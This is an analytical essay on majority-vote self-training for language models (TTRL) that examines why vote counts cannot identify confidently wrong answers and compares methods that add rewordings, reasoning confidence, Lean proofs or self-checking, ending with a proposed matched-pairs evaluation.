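
Suppose a model faces two questions and, on each, gives answer A with probability 0.55, answer B with probability 0.30, and various other answers the rest of the time. A is correct on the first question and B on the second. The votes follow the same distribution on both questions, so a rule that uses only the vote counts picks A with the same probability, s, on each. The rule is right with probability s on the first question and at most 1 − s on the second, so its average accuracy over the two cannot exceed one half.

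More samples would only measure the 0.55 and the 0.30 more precisely. A rule that raises an alarm or leaves doubtful questions out of training also fails, because it would act equally often on both questions. This is why Wang and colleagues describe a wrong answer that is also the most common one as "generally unidentifiable without external supervision".

A rule based on vote share can still do well on average. For example, keeping every leading answer with 55 per cent of the samples might give 80 per cent accuracy. But the votes don't show which fifth are wrong, and the accuracy has to be measured on questions with known answers. It may not carry over to another model, since strong agreement on GPQA-Diamond was a better sign of a correct answer for Qwen2.5-7B than for Llama-3-8B.

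To do better, a method needs information that the counts leave out, and each source of information requires an assumption.

| Extra information | How a method can use it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Related questions | Compare votes on different wordings of a question | Wrong answers change with the wording more than right ones do |
| The reasoning | Give confident reasoning more weight, or have the model check its solution | The model can tell sound reasoning from unsound |
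| Something outside the model | Run a program or a proof checker | The check tests the question actually asked, and seldom passes a wrong answer |

### Certifying the most common answer

Votes can show whether a program has sampled enough answers to find the model's most common one. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan turn this into a stopping rule, the martingale majority certificate, which works like a series of bets. The program starts with a stake of 1 and, before sampling each new answer, bets on the current leader against the runner-up. In a simple version, the stake grows by 50% if the new answer matches the leader, shrinks by 50% if it matches the runner-up, and otherwise stays the same.

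If the two answers are equally likely, the stake changes by an average factor of (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, so it has no tendency to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten. A parallel bet compares the leader with all the answers outside the top two combined. Sampling stops when both stakes reach 10. This rule has at most a 10 per cent chance of certifying the wrong leader.

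For a leader with probability p₁ and a runner-up with p₂, the number of samples needed is roughly

N ≈ 2(p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)² × ln(1/ε)

where ε is the permitted chance of error. In the earlier example, with a wrong answer at 0.40 and the right one at 0.35, certifying the wrong answer takes about 1,400 samples at ε = 0.1. One round of the simplified update with β = 1 moves the two answers to 0.64 and 0.21, and then about 21 samples are enough. Training on the vote makes the certificate far cheaper, but the certified answer is still wrong.

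On MATH-500, with a limit of 100 samples per problem, the rule used 74.9 on average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vote was right on 62.2 per cent of problems, the same as with all 100 samples, so the rule cut sampling by about a quarter but did not reduce the 37.8 per cent error rate. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found that leads tend to be narrower on harder problems, and suggest using narrow leads to decide which problems need an outside check. That would help with close votes but miss wrong answers with large leads.

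### Limiting the damage

Wang and colleagues propose a fix, PC-Dr.DPO, that weakens training on questions where the vote is close. It weights the pairs of matching and non-matching responses on which the model trains. Within each question, a pair's weight is proportional to ν^(1/b), where ν measures how strongly the current model already prefers the matching response, on a scale from 0 to 1, and b is proportional to the winning answer's share of the vote.

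Suppose a question has two pairs, with ν = 0.8 and ν = 0.4. Lowering b from 1 to 0.5 changes their weights from 0.67 and 0.33 to 0.80 and 0.20, which shifts weight towards the first pair, from which the model has less left to learn. It also lowers the upper limit on the size of the update by about a sixth. The model still trains at close to full strength on a wrong answer with 90 per cent of the votes, and training on a right answer with a narrow lead is weakened.

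PC-Dr.DPO also stores a question's responses the first time they all agree. If a later vote differs from the stored answer, the model trains on the stored responses instead. This protects an early unanimous answer from later drift, whether or not it was right. Removing the store lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.4 to 56.3 per cent.

Wang and colleagues report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best rival in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Their results table shows 18 wins and four ties, and the remaining two of the 24 are AIME 2025 runs in which every method collapsed. The largest gains came where ordinary TTRL did serious harm. On the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell to 10.9 per cent under TTRL but reached 45.3 per cent under PC-Dr.DPO, about six points above its starting score. Preventing such a collapse is valuable, but it mostly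 preserves answers the model already had.

Lin and colleagues' method, TTRL-Guard, uses the flip rate, which measures how often a question's winning answer changes. It makes three changes to TTRL:

- It gives a question less weight in training while its winner keeps changing. The weight has to apply to the question's whole contribution to the update, because GRPO would cancel it out if it only multiplied the rewards.
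- During the same period, it gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes, which is 16 votes out of 64.
- Once a contested question has settled on a dominant answer, it randomly skips some of that question's updates.

In the example with answers at 0.40 and 0.35, the right answer would usually get about 22 of 64 votes and earn the small reward. A right answer with 10 per cent of the samples would get nothing. The rule for skipping updates is subject to the identification problem, because a narrow win by a right answer looks just like a narrow win by a wrong one.

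*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that TTRL-Guard cut the share of degraded questions on Llama-3.2-3B from 60.2 to 28.0 per cent. The paper elsewhere gives 53.8 per cent for plain TTRL on MATH-500, so the starting figure is uncertain. It also reports 0.03 learned questions for every degraded one under TTRL-Guard, which implies that under 1 per cent of questions were learned. TTRL-Guard seems to have prevented many losses but corrected almost no answers that were wrong from the start.

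Average accuracy over four benchmarks was higher with the method than with TTRL, rising from 24.1 to 29.2 per cent for Llama, from 42.3 to 45.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.6 to 59.7 for Qwen3-4B. Lin and colleagues say the method works best when initial accuracy is between about 30 and 70 per cent, and that its settings need tuning for each dataset. Both conditions are awkward for a method meant to work without labels, because checking initial accuracy and comparing settings by accuracy both require an answer key.

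### Voting on a changed question or a changed model

*Co-rewarding* (2025) has the model answer a question and a reworded version of it, then uses the majority answer to each as the label for the other. A second variant takes its labels from a separate teacher model instead of directly from the model in training. Rewording helps if it stops the model's answers from agreeing on the same wrong one, but in the finance experiments described earlier, it often didn't do so.

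The rewording method has had mixed results against TTRL. When Wang and colleagues tested it under its earlier name, Co-Reward, it scored higher than TTRL in only two of their 30 combinations and lower in 23. Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, found that it did better than TTRL on Llama-3.2-3B, averaging 30.6 per cent over eight benchmarks against 27.8, but they found almost no difference on two Qwen3 models. They used rewordings written by Qwen3-32B, a larger model than any they trained, so the method had some outside help.

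Du and colleagues instead keep the question the same and change the model. They draw 16 samples, then make a temporary copy of the model and train it for one step to make its most confident word choices less likely. They draw 16 more samples from the copy. The pseudo-label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its shares in the two votes, 2p₀p₁/(p₀ + p₁), which favours answers that do reasonably well in both.

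Suppose answer A falls from 0.50 in the first vote to 0.10 in the second, while answer B stays at 0.30. Their harmonic means are 0.17 and 0.30, so B becomes the label. This corrects an error if B is right, but the numbers would be the same if A were right and the second vote had created an error. Du and colleagues' proof that their labels beat a plain vote assumes that the temporary training suppresses the wrong answer and preserves the right one. But the training step targets whichever answer the model was confident about, whether or not that answer is right.

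Models trained with the two-vote method scored slightly higher than those trained with TTRL. After training on about 14,000 DAPO problems, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 50.9 per cent, against 50.2 with TTRL and 53.5 with true labels. The second vote contributed little to this, since choosing labels by the first vote alone lowered the average over five benchmarks only from 56.3 to 56.0 per cent. Always training on the copy's samples, instead of waiting until the model's answers mostly agreed, lowered it to 53.4. The researchers acknowledge that the method can reinforce an error when both votes favour the same wrong answer.

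*Beyond Majority Voting* (a 2025 paper unrelated to the one of the same title on groups of models) introduces SCOPE, a method that uses the reasoning itself. SCOPE splits each response into steps, averages the model's confidence over each step and then over the response, and weights the vote by the result. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 62.2 per cent over four benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for TTRL. The gain may not come from better votes, because SCOPE also gives different labels to different groups of samples, which encourages variety. Confidence weighting alone had no reliable benefit in Althoubi's tests. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, SCOPE averaged 42.0 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B, slightly below TTRL's 42.3.

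### Votes propose, proofs decide

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the vote only to choose which answer to check. The model answers each problem eight times. Other software translates the problem and the winning answer into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and searches for a proof. If it finds one, the samples with that answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Checking only the winner takes less computation, but a right answer that loses the vote is never checked.

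A failed search is ambiguous. The answer may be wrong, the translation may be faulty, or the proof may be too hard to find. Chen and colleagues then use a fallback reward. Let α be the winner's share of the vote. For each sample outside the winning group, let z be the share of the other losing samples that give the same answer, and z̄ the average of z. With c = 0.01, the rewards are

winning answer: −cα + cα²

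any other answer: α(z − z̄) + cα²

They describe this as a penalty on the unproved winner. After GRPO rescales the rewards, its effect depends heavily on how the other votes fall:

| Votes out of 8 | Advantage of the winner | Advantage of the runner-up | Advantage of a lone answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | −0.77 | +1.29 | none |
| 4, 3 and 1 | −0.02 | +0.84 | −2.42 |

With votes of 4, 3 and 1, the winner receives almost no penalty, and the answer with one vote receives the heaviest. In both cases the fallback promotes the runner-up, although nothing has checked that answer either. This helps if the runner-up is right, but does harm if the winner was right and the software failed to prove it.

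The weak point of the check is the translation into Lean, because a valid proof can be about the wrong problem if the translation changed the meaning. Such failures are fairly common. The check accepted 88.0 per cent of correct answers, and 84.5 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct. If the majority vote were right on 70 per cent of questions, these figures would imply that the check also accepted about 38 per cent of the wrong majority answers. A language model acting as judge accepted more of the correct answers, 96.1 per cent, but only 75.9 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct.

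The table shows average scores over nine benchmarks, in per cent, after training on 7,500 MATH problems.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof, or else the majority vote | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Proof, or else nothing | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof, or else the fallback (JURY-RL) | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

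JURY-RL came close to training on true answers with all three models. Chen and colleagues also conclude that rewarding unproved winners speeds up collapse, because models trained that way did worse than models trained on a plain majority vote. But by their own definition, the two methods give the same rewards, since the winner earns 1 with or without a proof. Their results still differ by 4 and 7 points on the Qwen models. Unless the programs differed in some other way, two runs with the same rewards can end further apart than JURY-RL and the plain vote did. Measuring how much the proofs contributed would require several training runs per method.

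### A model that checks its own work

An outside check is most useful when a solution is hard to find but easy to verify. He et al. tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 7 and 25 and a target of 46, the player has to find 25 + 3 × 7, but anyone can confirm it in two steps. They trained Qwen3 models on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote a solution, then judged it in response to a separate prompt, and that judgment served as the reward.

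This worked much better than rewarding the model's confidence. At around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate, apparently because the model had found solutions that it wrongly approved. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50 per cent, while the share of truly correct solutions kept rising. Qwen3-1.7B, which had been trained to follow instructions, rose from just over 60 per cent to more than 80. The base version of the same model learned with only one of the two checking prompts.

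He and colleagues classify self-checking as an external reward, but it is only partly external. The result of the arithmetic does not depend on how many samples agree, and the verdict uses the solution's content, so the identification argument does not apply. However, the judge is the same model as the one in training. If it misreads a rule of the puzzle when solving, it may misread it again when checking. A calculator would be fully external, and for Countdown it would also take less compute. The experiment shows that self-checking can work on a task where checking is simple, but not whether it works where no program can do the checking. It also did not compare self-checking with majority voting.

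He and colleagues list other tasks whose answers are easy to check. A program can test a proposed integral numerically at a few points, run code against test cases, check a formal proof or compare a prediction with a simulation. With ordinary text, a model can check itself in a different way, by predicting the next words and comparing them with what the author wrote.

In many subjects, no program can check whether an answer is correct. This is true of medical diagnoses, readings of contracts and most graduate-level science questions, and an expert may need as long to check a response as to write one. Some of these answers eventually get an outside test, when a treatment fails or an experiment produces a result, but such tests are too slow and expensive to use for rewarding millions of samples. A second language model is quicker, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

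### A test with matched pairs

Average accuracy cannot show whether an internal method corrects wrong majorities, because preventing a collapse or encouraging variety also raises it. A more direct test, based on the identification argument, would use an answer key to pair questions that closely match in the untrained model's vote shares for the leading answer and the runner-up, but where the leading answer is right on only one of them. Researchers would need at least 256 samples per question to match the pairs well, and questions newer than the model's training data.

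Researchers would then test how well each method identifies the wrong leading answer in each pair, after fixing its settings on different questions. A rule that uses only the votes would score about 50 per cent. With around 200 pairs, researchers would have a good chance of distinguishing a method with 60 per cent accuracy from chance. They could compare rewordings, the second vote after temporary training, confidence in the reasoning, self-checking and a proof checker on the same pairs.

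Researchers should then train a model on each method's results, because a signal that identifies errors before training may stop doing so once the model learns to satisfy it. A control copy of the model would get the same number of changed labels, assigned at random among questions with similar votes. Self-correction would have good support if a method without an outside check beat chance on the pairs, and its model then corrected more wrong majority answers than the control without losing more right ones. If only the proof checker passed both tests, majority-vote self-training would need an outside check wherever the model's most common answer is often wrong.
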